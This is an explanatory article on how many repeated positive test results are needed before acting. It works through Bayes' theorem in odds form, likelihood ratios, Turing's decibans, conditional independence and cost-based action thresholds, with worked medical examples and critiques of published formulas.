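# How many repeated tests to require before acting on a result

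## What a single test result is worth

Repeat testing means applying a fallible test more than once to the same case before acting on the result. Doctors do it when a screening test for an infection comes back positive, and engineers do it when an inspection flags a part as faulty. Repetition guards against error, but each further test takes money and time, and requiring many positive results means missing some real cases. The right number of tests depends on how accurate the test is, how common the problem is among the cases tested, how bad each kind of mistake is, and the price of another test. The first question is how far a single result should change a reasonable person's opinion.

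### Counting the results in 10,000 people

The condition is whatever the test looks for, such as an infection, a fault or a wrong answer. Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the probability that the test is positive when the condition is present. Specificity is the probability that it is negative when the condition is absent. Altman and Bland (1994) calculate both for a liver scan in *Diagnostic tests 1*. The scan was abnormal in 231 of the 258 patients with abnormal livers, so its sensitivity was 90%. It was normal in only 54 of the 86 patients with normal livers, so its specificity was 63%.

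A single score for overall accuracy would hide that difference and can mislead badly. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of University of York course notes, gives the example of a test that always comes back negative. If 5% of people have the disease, this test is right 95% of the time but never identifies anyone who has it.

The third number, the base rate or prevalence, is the share of the people actually being tested who have the condition.

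Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of them have the condition. The test comes back positive for 90 of the 100 people who have the condition and for 495 (5%) of the 9,900 who do not.

| Result | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

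A clinic that treated everyone with a positive result would treat 585 people. Of these treatments, 495 would be false alarms, meaning that the clinic acted as if the condition were present when it was absent. The clinic would also have 10 missed cases, people with the condition whom it failed to treat. Both terms describe the clinic's actions. A wrong result does no such harm until somebody relies on it, so a second test can help by exposing the error first.

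The positive predictive value is the probability that the condition is present given a positive result. Here it is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%, which most people find surprisingly low. People without the condition outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more positives than a high detection rate among the few who have it. Better sensitivity would hardly help. The York notes use a sensitivity of 95% with the same prevalence and specificity, and get 16%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would reduce the false positives among the same 10,000 people from 495 to about 10, and the predictive value would rise to about 90%.

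Even with a very specific test, though, the share of positives that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate. Plus' *The positive predictive value* (2021) gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. When 2% of the population have the disease, 94% of the positives are correct, but when 0.2% have it, only 61% are. Germany's public health institute published a starker comparison for rapid coronavirus tests, which Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) repeat in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. The same test had a predictive value of 2.0% when 5 in every 10,000 people were infected and 81.6% when 1,000 were. A predictive value therefore applies only to a test in a particular population, and quoting one means assuming a base rate, which is not always easy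 to choose well.

Training does not seem to keep people from getting this wrong. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that also accounted for confidence. The sample is small, but the finding fits decades of earlier work. One common error is to mistake the sensitivity for the predictive value, which would mean answering 90% instead of 15.4% in the example above. Another is to underweight or ignore the base rate.

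### Odds and likelihood ratios

Counting people works well for one test, but odds are easier to use for several. The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 50% to odds of 1 to 1.

The 585 positives in the table consist of 100 × 0.90 people with the condition and 9,900 × 0.05 people without it. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that a person with a positive result has the condition:

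(100 × 0.90) / (9,900 × 0.05) = (100 / 9,900) × (0.90 / 0.05)

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a result is when the condition is present than when it is absent. This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The ratio for a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90/0.05 = 18. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

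A positive result therefore turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 18/(18 + 99) = 15.4%, matching the count. A negative result turns the same starting odds into about 0.105 to 99, a probability of roughly 0.11%, or one person in 940.

According to Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, doctors usually regard a likelihood ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a disease and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it. A ratio of 18 is strong evidence by that standard, but it still leaves the condition improbable, because the probability after a test also depends on the probability before it. In their example, a history of heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease. For a patient whose symptoms already suggest a 10% chance of the disease, that history raises the probability to 69%.

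Deeks and Altman also point out that a test can have more than two results. They sort patients into four groups by how much they have smoked and give each group its own ratio. Reducing such a scale to "positive" and "negative" can lose information, because a reading far above the cut-off may be much stronger evidence than one just above it.

The ratio is useful in practice because a doctor can combine it with whatever base rate suits the patient. This requires sensitivity and specificity to stay about the same across groups of patients. They may differ, for instance, if a study measured them on people who were already very ill.

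Whether odds are easier for people to use depends on the number of tests. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem in two forms, one with counts of people and one with odds and likelihood ratios. For a single positive result, 36.2% got the right answer with counts and 21.6% with odds. For two positive results in a row, 4.9% got it right with counts and 10.6% with odds.

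The arithmetic explains the reversal. With odds, the students started at 10 to 990 and had to multiply the first number by the likelihood ratio of 8 for each positive result, which gives 80 to 990 after one test and 640 to 990 after two. With counts, they had to convert the numbers of people back into rates and apply those rates to the people left over from the first test. About nine in ten still failed the two-test problem with the easier method, so odds are better suited to designing a testing rule than to explaining results to patients.

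### Adding up the evidence

If every result multiplies the odds, a long series of results means a long string of multiplications. Logarithms simplify this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War codebreaking paper typeset in 2015, Alan Turing added the logarithms of ratios because some of the products involved thousands of factors. His unit was the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio. He introduced it by working out the odds that a man had died of heart failure. On his admittedly invented figures, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man's death in bed adds 4.3 decibans, his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10.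 The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

On the same scale, the person tested in the main example starts at −20.0 decibans. A positive result adds 12.6 and a negative one subtracts 9.8. A single positive therefore brings the total to −7.4, still well below zero, where the person is as likely to have the condition as not.

A positive result always adds 12.6 decibans, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. It raises a probability of 1% by 14 percentage points, 50% by almost 45, and 99% by less than one. Decibans also make mixed results easy to interpret. One positive and one negative, in either order, leave a net gain of 2.8 decibans, which raises a probability of 1% to about 1.9%.

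The idea predates Turing. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". The name is still used, although some writers apply it to the ratio itself. The commentary *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* objects to this and would call the ratio the "value" of the evidence and keep "weight" for its logarithm, because weights are added together.

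### Conditional independence

Adding up results like this is legitimate only if each one brings its full weight regardless of the others. The name for this property is conditional independence: given the true state, knowing one test result does not change the probability of the next. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, write it as

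P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

where A and B are the two results and C is the true state. The epidemiology website Epitools has a more practical wording: the sensitivity and specificity of one test stay the same whatever the other test showed. In the example, a second test would then detect 90% of the 90 people whom the first test detected, and also 90% of the 10 whom it missed. It would repeat the error for only 5% of the 495 false positives.

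The pieces of evidence have to be independent in both states. Turing explicitly asked that they be independent among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not.

Conditional independence differs from ordinary independence, which two tests of the same person almost never have. In the example, 5.9% of all people test positive, but about 18% of those who have already tested positive once would do so again, because that group contains a much larger share of people with the condition. The two results are related only because both depend on whether the person has the condition. Salinas and Stanford illustrate this with a dog that barks mostly when its owner, Carol, is out. Carol is more often at home after six in the evening, so the barking varies with the time of day. But for someone who already knows whether Carol is at home, knowing the time doesn't help predict whether the dog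 will bark.

The simplest formulas for repeated tests all assume conditional independence, often because data are lacking. Many studies evaluate each test in isolation, so they can't show how the errors of two tests overlap. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption a strong one. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) relies on it to calculate how many positive results a diagnosis needs, but warns that the same test, under the same conditions and perhaps with the same person reading it, may not provide a truly independent observation. If the errors tend to recur, a second positive adds less evidence than the first. The simple formulas can still be useful, provided someone has thought about the approximation. Turing, for example, treated successive letters of a coded message as independent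 while admitting that this was not quite correct, and found the approximation good enough to work with.

### Other kinds of repeated testing

All of this applies to repeated tests of one case, done close enough together that the true state doesn't change, to decide what to do about that case. Periodic screening is a different problem because the true state can change between tests. A woman who has a mammogram every two years may be healthy at one visit and have a tumour at the next, so a negative result and a later positive one can both be correct. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from all her visits would treat an old result as evidence about her present state. For this reason, Fanshawe and colleagues group methods for screening and monitoring separately.

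Repeating a measurement to estimate an average is different again. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure five times wants a more precise number. Independent random errors partly cancel in the average, so its typical error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. Whether to act becomes a question only when somebody compares the average with a cut-off.

The phrase "sequential testing" can refer to different problems. Balayla uses it for one test that a doctor repeats on the same patient. Fanshawe and colleagues use similar language for a chain of tests, often different ones, in which one result may determine whether the next test takes place. They also call this serial or conditional testing, as opposed to parallel testing, where everyone takes every test. Statisticians often mean sequential analysis, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for industrial quality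 control. In sequential analysis, the investigator examines the data as they arrive and stops according to a rule chosen in advance.

Operations research, the mathematical study of efficient decisions, uses the term "sequential testing problem" for a different task, which is to find the cheapest order in which to inspect the parts of a system until it is clear whether the whole system works (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*). If the system needs every part, for example, the inspector should start with parts that are cheap to check and likely to have failed. Each inspection reveals the true state of the part, so the inspector never has a reason to repeat one.

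## How sure one must be before acting

In the example of 10,000 people, a positive result left a 15.4% chance that the condition was present. Whether a clinic should treat at 15.4% depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the treatment is a short course of a safe drug and the untreated disease is deadly, 15.4% is well above what is needed. If the treatment is removing an organ, 15.4% is probably far too low.

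The action threshold is the probability of the condition above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. Expected cost is the average cost over many similar cases, with each outcome weighted by its probability, and it can include deaths, pain, money and lost time. Medical writers usually speak of a treatment threshold, but *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* uses a broader term because the same reasoning applies to referring a patient elsewhere or telling someone they have an untreatable disease.

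### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the condition is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. Acting is a mistake only if the condition is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Not acting is a mistake only if the condition is present, so its expected cost is p × M. At the threshold p* the two are equal:

(1 − p*) × F = p* × M

p* = F / (F + M)

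M is how much worse off a person with the condition is without treatment than with it, and F is how much worse off a person without the condition is with treatment than without it. Because a sick person may suffer side effects or die even with treatment, M must subtract that harm from the harm of going untreated. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) starts with four losses, one for each combination of state and decision. Setting the expected losses of acting and not acting equal leaves only two differences, M and F.

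Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either.

| Relative costs | Threshold | Odds at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally costly | 1/2 = 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Missed case 20 times as costly | 1/21 = 4.8% | 1 to 20 |
| False alarm 20 times as costly | 20/21 = 95.2% | 20 to 1 |

This holds in the earlier example. Treating all 585 people with a positive result means 495 false alarms, and treating none of them means 90 missed cases. If the two mistakes are equally bad, treating nobody is better. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the 90 missed cases count for as much as 1,800 false alarms, and treating everyone is better. The two options are equally good when a missed case is 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because 495/90 = 5.5.

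The formula also shows what a given threshold implies about the two kinds of mistake. Anyone who insists on a probability p before acting is treating a false alarm as p/(1 − p) times as bad as a missed case. Demanding 99% certainty, as the standard for HIV diagnosis does, implies a ratio of 99 to 1. Demanding 99.9% raises it to 999 to 1. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) quotes the legal maxim that it is better for a thousand guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Taken literally, this requires a probability of guilt of at least 99.9%. Albert likens it to a medical maxim, "When in doubt, diagnose illness," because each is meant to avoid the mistake that people in that field consider worse. In medicine that mistake is the missed case, so the maxim implies a threshold below 50%.

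### Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed this threshold for medical treatment in a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a patient who either has or does not have one particular disease, an effective treatment for it, and a doctor who must decide while still unsure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the 1975 formula as

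threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Here B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above. The benefit must be net because, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the model assumes that treatment has the same drawbacks for sick patients as for healthy ones. The 1975 threshold applies when no more tests are available. Pauker and Kassirer's second article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added two thresholds for deciding whether to test first.

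Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through a case of suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and block an artery in the lung. Anticoagulant drugs reduce that danger but can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema estimated the short-term risk of death from the medical literature:

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Clot present | 2% | 10% |
| No clot | 1% | 0% |

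Treatment saves 8 in every 100 patients who have a clot and kills 1 in every 100 who do not. The threshold for treating is therefore a clot probability of 1/(1 + 8), or 11.1%. At that probability, about 1.1% of patients die with or without treatment. At a probability of 20%, 1.2% die with treatment and 2.0% without it. Using the full 10% death rate among untreated patients with a clot as the harm of a missed case would give a threshold of 9.1%, which is too low because treatment does not prevent all of those deaths.

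### Significance levels and target error rates

People also often set a standard of proof by limiting how often a test errs. A significance level, usually 5% or 1%, limits the probability of a positive finding when there is nothing to find. A factory might similarly require its inspectors to miss no more than 1% of faulty parts. Such limits do not depend on the base rate, because each applies within a single group, such as healthy people or faulty parts.

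The test in the main example meets a 5% significance level, since only 5% of people without the condition test positive. After a positive result, the chance of having the condition is 1.8% if one person in 1,000 has it, 15.4% if one in 100 does, and 81.8% if one in five does. A doctor with an action threshold of 50% should act only in the last case. The threshold depends only on the consequences of acting or not acting, but the doctor compares it with a probability that already takes the base rate into account.

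Fixed significance levels also don't reflect how harmful each kind of error is. Albert calls the 0.05 and 0.01 conventions arbitrary and gives the example of screening for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless doctors catch it early. Albert argues that a missed case is so harmful that screening must miss fewer than 1% of cases, even if the "false-positive rate" is 95%, which seems to mean that 95% of the positive results are wrong. Following up a result that is right only 5% of the time makes sense if a missed case is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For a diagnosis that carries a stigma and leads to little useful treatment, Albert would guard against false positives instead.

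### Unknown and disputed costs

The algebra is hard to fault, but it requires values for F and M, which often nobody can estimate with any precision. A range may be enough. Habbema supposes that a doctor knows only that the benefit of anticoagulants is between 5 and 15 times the risk. The threshold then lies between 6.3% and 16.7%. The doctor should not treat below that range and should treat above it, so the exact ratio matters only within it.

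Nixon and colleagues start with the patient's probability, p, and calculate how many times as bad as a false alarm a missed case would have to be to justify acting. That ratio is (1 − p)/p, so at a probability of 20%, a missed case must be at least 4 times as bad. Nobody has to state a ratio in advance, and many people who could not name one can still say whether theirs is above or below 4. Precision also matters less when the evidence is strong. In the main example, a positive result multiplies the odds by 18, while a threefold error in the ratio changes the odds required for acting by only a factor of 3.

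A deeper objection is that some harms have no common scale. The standard way to build one is to offer a person a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, then adjust the odds until the person has no preference. Albert doubts that people can compare death or pain with money or lost work in this way, and questions whether their choices between gambles reveal what they value. One reply, which Albert also gives, is that people already accept some risk of death when they drive or climb mountains. *What Is Unnecessary Surgery* goes further and argues that nobody can judge whether an operation is necessary without making all the outcomes that matter comparable. These replies show that people make such trade-offs but not that they make them consistently, and on that point Albert's doubt seems justified.

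Sometimes one can make a decision without putting different kinds of harm on a common scale. Nixon and colleagues describe a healthy 40-year-old woman who goes to an emergency department with chest pain and is found to have bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection. The chance that symptoms will develop is about 6%, so antibiotics are worthwhile only if leaving her untreated is at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They make this comparison separately for illness, public health and money. They judge that the ratio is below 16 to 1 for all three, so they recommend watchful waiting without having to combine them.

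The harms may also fall on different people. Needless antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which harm other patients, and a missed infection can spread to people who had no say in the decision. Even when only the patient is at risk, a doctor may weigh the harms differently from the patient. Albert argues that one person's values do not apply to another, and that recalculating them for every patient is hardly practical. He reports Kassirer's reply that people's values are often similar, and that an imperfect analysis is still considerably better than informal reasoning.

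Djulbegovic and colleagues build the patient's values into the formula:

threshold = weight × treatment harm / (relative risk reduction × risk without treatment)

The weight expresses how much the patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1% of those who take it and halves a 10% risk of an equally serious complication. With a weight of 1, the threshold is 1%/(50% × 10%) = 20%. If the patient minds the drug's harm twice as much as the disease's, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 40%.

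This accounts for differences in taste, but a decision that affects several people also requires a judgement about whose losses count, which no formula can provide. An analyst can still calculate a threshold from each point of view. If the probability is above all of the thresholds, or below all of them, the disagreement does not affect the decision.

In the same drug example, a doctor might estimate the chance of the future complication instead of the chance of the disease. The right threshold is then 2%, because a 20% chance of having the disease combined with a 10% risk of the complication makes a 2% chance overall. Applying the 20% threshold to that estimate would count the risk of the complication twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this error wherever doctors define a disease by the events that treatment should prevent, as with recurrent blood clots.

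### The thresholds that doctors use

Researchers can infer doctors' thresholds from their choices or ask for them directly, but asking is difficult. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism* asked physicians what risk of a clot they would consider high and how many hospital patients they would give a preventive drug to avoid one clot. One physician answered the second question with 2,000 and another with one million, and the researchers excluded both answers as outliers. Converting such answers into thresholds is also error-prone. If the drug prevents 37% of clots, a physician willing to treat 100 patients to prevent one clot has a threshold of 1/(100 × 0.37), or 2.7%. The study describes multiplying 1/100 by 37% instead of dividing, and multiplying would give 0.37%.

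For tuberculosis, stated and calculated thresholds are far apart. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found only five studies that had estimated one. Two of them compared the thresholds that health professionals stated with thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment:

| Threshold for treating tuberculosis | Rwanda (28 people) | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh (242 people) |
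|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| Calculated from their own estimates, with cost and regret | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Calculated from their own estimates, without cost and regret | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Calculated from published estimates | 2.7% | 5.9% |

A threshold of 2.7% implies that leaving a case untreated is 36 times as bad as treating needlessly, while a threshold of 52.5% implies that treating needlessly is slightly worse. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians feel more responsible for a death they cause by treating than for one they allow by not treating. That might explain part of the gap in Rwanda, where including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Including them did not raise the calculated threshold in the South Asian study.

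Doctors do seem to respond to consequences in the right direction, even if their stated numbers do not match the formula. *How do physicians decide to treat* reports an experiment with 41 participants. For a case of possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, 98% chose to treat in the original version and 39% in a version with a higher threshold for treatment. For a case of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the shares were 66% in the original version, 20% with a higher threshold and 88% with a lower one.

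A high threshold can also be reasonable if not acting today only delays action. Suppose permanently missing a case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 4.8%. If the patient can safely return in a week, and the wait does a tenth as much harm as a permanent miss, then missing the case today does only twice as much harm as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to 33%.

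A study of tuberculosis in people with HIV, which de Rooij and colleagues review, fits this pattern. Clinicians in South Africa made decisions about hypothetical patients with randomly varied probabilities of the disease, and the thresholds were inferred from those decisions. For hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 79.6% if they were stable but 3.4% if they were unstable. For unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, it was 0%. The clinicians could also order a test, so the high thresholds for stable patients may partly reflect a preference for testing before treating.

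## How many positive results in a row reach that level

In the main example, a single positive result means there is a 15.4% chance that the condition is present. That is enough for a doctor whose action threshold is 4.8%, but one whose threshold is 95.2% could repeat the test before acting. If the results are conditionally independent, each further positive also multiplies the odds by 18.

| Positive results in a row | Odds | Probability | Decibans |
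|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | −20.0 |
| 1 | 18 to 99 | 15.4% | −7.4 |
| 2 | 324 to 99 | 76.6% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 5,832 to 99 | 98.3% | 17.7 |
| 4 | 104,976 to 99 | 99.9% | 30.3 |

The cautious doctor should act after three positives in a row. The second positive raises the probability most, by 61 percentage points. Among people who tested positive the first time, 81 of the 90 with the condition test positive again, compared with only about 25 of the 495 without it.

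### The counting formula

A formula gives the number of positives directly. After n positives, the odds are

odds after n positives = odds before × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

These odds must be at least as high as the target odds. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(target odds / odds before) / ln(likelihood ratio), rounded up to a whole number

Here ln is the natural logarithm, but any base gives the same answer. For a target of 95%, the target odds are 19 to 1 and the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the odds must grow by a factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. The formula gives 7.54/2.89 = 2.6, which rounds up to three positives. In decibans, the person needs 32.7, and each positive adds 12.6.

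The target should come from the costs of the two mistakes. At the action threshold, the odds equal F/M, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed case. The formula then becomes

n = [ln((1 − base rate) / base rate) + ln(F / M)] / ln(likelihood ratio), again rounded up

With a base rate of 1%, the main example gives these results:

| Relative costs | Before rounding | Positives required |
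|---|---|---|
| Missed case 100 times as bad | 0.0 | 0 |
| Missed case 20 times as bad | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both equally bad | 1.6 | 2 |
| False alarm 20 times as bad | 2.6 | 3 |
| False alarm 1,000 times as bad | 4.0 | 4 |

In the top row, the base rate alone justifies acting, though a negative result could still change the decision. The table also shows that a doctor needs only a rough estimate of how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, because that ratio must change by a factor of 18 to add or remove one required positive. A doctor who cannot say whether the ratio is 4 or 50 should require three positives either way.

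### Rare conditions

Rarer conditions require more positives, but the number grows slowly. For a 95% target, the same test gives:

| Base rate | Before rounding | Positives required | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2 | 97.3% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 3 | 98.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 4 | 99.1% |
| 0.01% | 4.2 | 5 | 99.5% |

A tenfold fall in the base rate divides the starting odds by about 10. One extra positive multiplies the odds by 18, which more than makes up for the fall. Offsetting the fall exactly would take ln 10 / ln 18, or about 0.8, extra positives. It would take about 2.1 for a test with a likelihood ratio of 3 and about 0.5 for a test with a ratio of 90.

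Raising the target from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the target odds by about 10, so it also adds 0.8 of a test. No number of positive results reaches 100%, because that would require infinite odds.

Because the formula's result is rounded up to a whole number of tests, it can require another positive when the probability is only just below the target. If one person in 100,000 has the condition, five positives in a row give a probability of 94.97%. A clinic that applied a 95% target literally would require a sixth positive because of a shortfall of 0.03 percentage points, and few targets are precise enough to justify that.

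Solving the formula for the base rate gives the lowest base rate at which a given number of positives is enough. For a 95% target, the base rate must be at least 51.4% with one positive, 5.5% with two, 0.32% with three and 0.018% with four. A clinic that knows only that between 0.5% and 5% of its patients have the condition should therefore require three positives.

The COVID-19 Testing and Screening Expert Advisory Panel's *Priority strategies to optimize self-testing in Canada* (2021) mentions the same calculation for a single test, in which anyone who chooses a minimum predictive value can work out the lowest acceptable prevalence. In the panel's example, a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and at a prevalence of 0.01%, 92% of its positives are false. The panel advised people to confirm a positive self-test with a laboratory test. At that prevalence, two independent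 positives from the example test would give a 98.8% probability of infection.

### Why specificity usually matters more

The test's accuracy enters the formula only through the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Changing one number at a time shows how differently the two affect the count, for a base rate of 1% and a 95% target:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Before rounding | Positives required |
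|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 18 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 100% | 95% | 20 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 95% | 10 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 99% | 90 | 1.7 | 2 |

Losing 5 points of specificity lowers the ratio here slightly more than losing 40 points of sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to its maximum of 100% would only increase the ratio from 18 to 20. But the false-positive rate can fall from 5% to 1% or 0.1%, and each tenfold cut multiplies the ratio by 10.

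In *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* (2020), the obstetrician Jacques Balayla also argues that specificity matters more than sensitivity, partly because it appears three times in one of the paper's formulas and sensitivity only twice. That reason is weak, since a simpler version of the same formula contains each of them once. A better reason is that specificity determines the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and the denominator is small, so a small change in specificity has a large effect on the ratio. One more point of sensitivity raises the ratio from 18 to 18.2, while one more point of specificity raises it to 22.5. For any test whose positives count in favour of the condition, a small change in specificity affects the ratio more than an equal change in sensitivity.

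This applies only to the number of positives required. Sensitivity matters a great deal for how many people with the condition will produce them.

### Balayla's tables

Balayla derived the counting formula in the 2022 paper on sequential testing by solving Bayes' theorem for n, the number of positive results. The derivation is sound. The paper also has tables for target probabilities of 50%, 75%, 95% and 99%, with one row for each value of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

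The row in Balayla's table closest to the main example is for a likelihood ratio of about 20, which has a natural logarithm of 3. At a prevalence of 2%, Balayla gives 1.30 positives for a 50% target, 1.66 for 75%, 2.28 for 95% and 2.83 for 99%. Rounded up to whole tests, that is two positives for the 50% and 75% targets and three for the 95% and 99% targets. The target matters more when the test is weak. With a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, the same four targets require four, five, seven and nine positives.

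*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (Balayla, 2024) describes a rule of thumb by Medow and Lucey that avoids logarithms, for tests with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% to 90%. The rule divides probabilities into five bands, from "very unlikely" (below 10%) to "very likely" (above 90%), and each positive moves the patient up one band, so getting from the bottom band to the top always takes four positives. For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the formula gives three if the starting probability is 9% and ten if it is one in a million. The rule is inaccurate here because its lowest band covers such a wide range of odds, although Medow and Lucey advise against testing patients in that band.

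Balayla also reproduces a scale by Van den Ende and colleagues that uses rounded logarithms of likelihood ratios. A result with a ratio of 10 scores 1 and is called a "good confirmer", while one with a ratio of 100 scores 2 and is called a "very strong confirmer". Raising the probability from 1% to 95% takes about 3.3 points, so four good confirmers or two very strong ones are enough. The scale is Turing's method with a unit ten times as large, and it is accurate enough for most decisions.

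Balayla had no clinical data to check the 2022 paper's tables against and recommends them mainly as a guide to how far to trust a screening result. When a doctor tests someone because of symptoms or a known exposure, the starting point should be that person's own probability of having the condition, not the prevalence in the general population. Balayla also advises leaving time between tests if the quantity they measure fluctuates slowly, and confirming the result with a different test if one exists.

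Another of the paper's conditions seems unnecessary. Balayla writes that the results are valid only if people who test negative are also retested. The 81 and 25 people who test positive twice in the main example all tested positive the first time, so retesting everyone else would not change either number.

### When more positives lead to certainty

Over a very long run of positives, the probability of the condition approaches 100% if the likelihood ratio is above 1, that is, if sensitivity exceeds 1 − specificity. The same paper wrongly states that the probability approaches 100% if sensitivity is above 50%, stays at the base rate if sensitivity is exactly 50%, and falls to zero if it is lower.

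A test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99% misses most people who have the condition but rarely gives a false positive, so its likelihood ratio is 40. Starting from 1%, the probability of having the condition rises to 28.8% after one positive, 94.2% after two and 99.8% after three. According to the paper's rule, it should fall towards zero. Under the same rule, the probability should rise with a test that has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 30%. It actually falls with each positive, because healthy people test positive 70% of the time, more often than sick people do.

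The 50% rule holds for a test whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, because such a test has a likelihood ratio above 1 exactly when both exceed 50%. The mistake does not affect the counting formula or the tables, which use the likelihood ratio. Later, Balayla finds the correct dividing line, noting that the formula gives a negative number of tests when sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1. To fix this, the paper rounds up to a whole number, but −2.8 rounds up to −2, which is still negative. When the sum is below 1, a negative answer means that no run of positives will reach the target. The test may still be useful if the doctor swaps the meanings of its two results.

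### The prevalence threshold

The counting formula needs a target, and Balayla has proposed one that doesn't depend on costs. It comes from the "prevalence threshold", a measure that *A statistical comparison between Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), prevalence threshold, and Fowlkes-Mallows* (2023) describes as often used in obstetrics and gynaecology.

Plotting the predictive value of one positive result against the base rate gives a curve that, for a useful test, rises steeply and then flattens. The prevalence threshold is the base rate at which this curve bends most sharply:

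prevalence threshold = 1 / (1 + √(likelihood ratio))

For the test in the main example, this base rate is 1/(1 + √18), or 19.1%, and a positive result there has a predictive value of 80.9%. The two figures always add up to 100% because the positive result takes the person from below even odds to an equal distance above them, in this case from 6.3 decibans below to 6.3 above.

The predictive value rises smoothly through the prevalence threshold, from 66.7% at a base rate of 10% to 80.9% at 19.1% and 88.5% at 30%. The threshold is only the point where the slope of the curve passes through 1, so that a small rise in the base rate produces an equal rise in the predictive value. The bend in the curve also depends on the axes. If log odds after the test are plotted against log odds before it, the curve becomes a straight line, because a positive result adds 12.6 decibans whatever the starting odds.

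Balayla applied the idea to a coronavirus test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which give a prevalence threshold of 9.3%. Because less than 9.3% of the population was infected at any one time, Balayla concluded that a significant proportion of the positive results were false. But a base rate below the threshold doesn't imply that. At a base rate of 9%, 90% of positives would be correct, while at 1% only 49% would be. Many people also sought a test because they had symptoms, so the base rate among those tested was probably higher than in the whole population.

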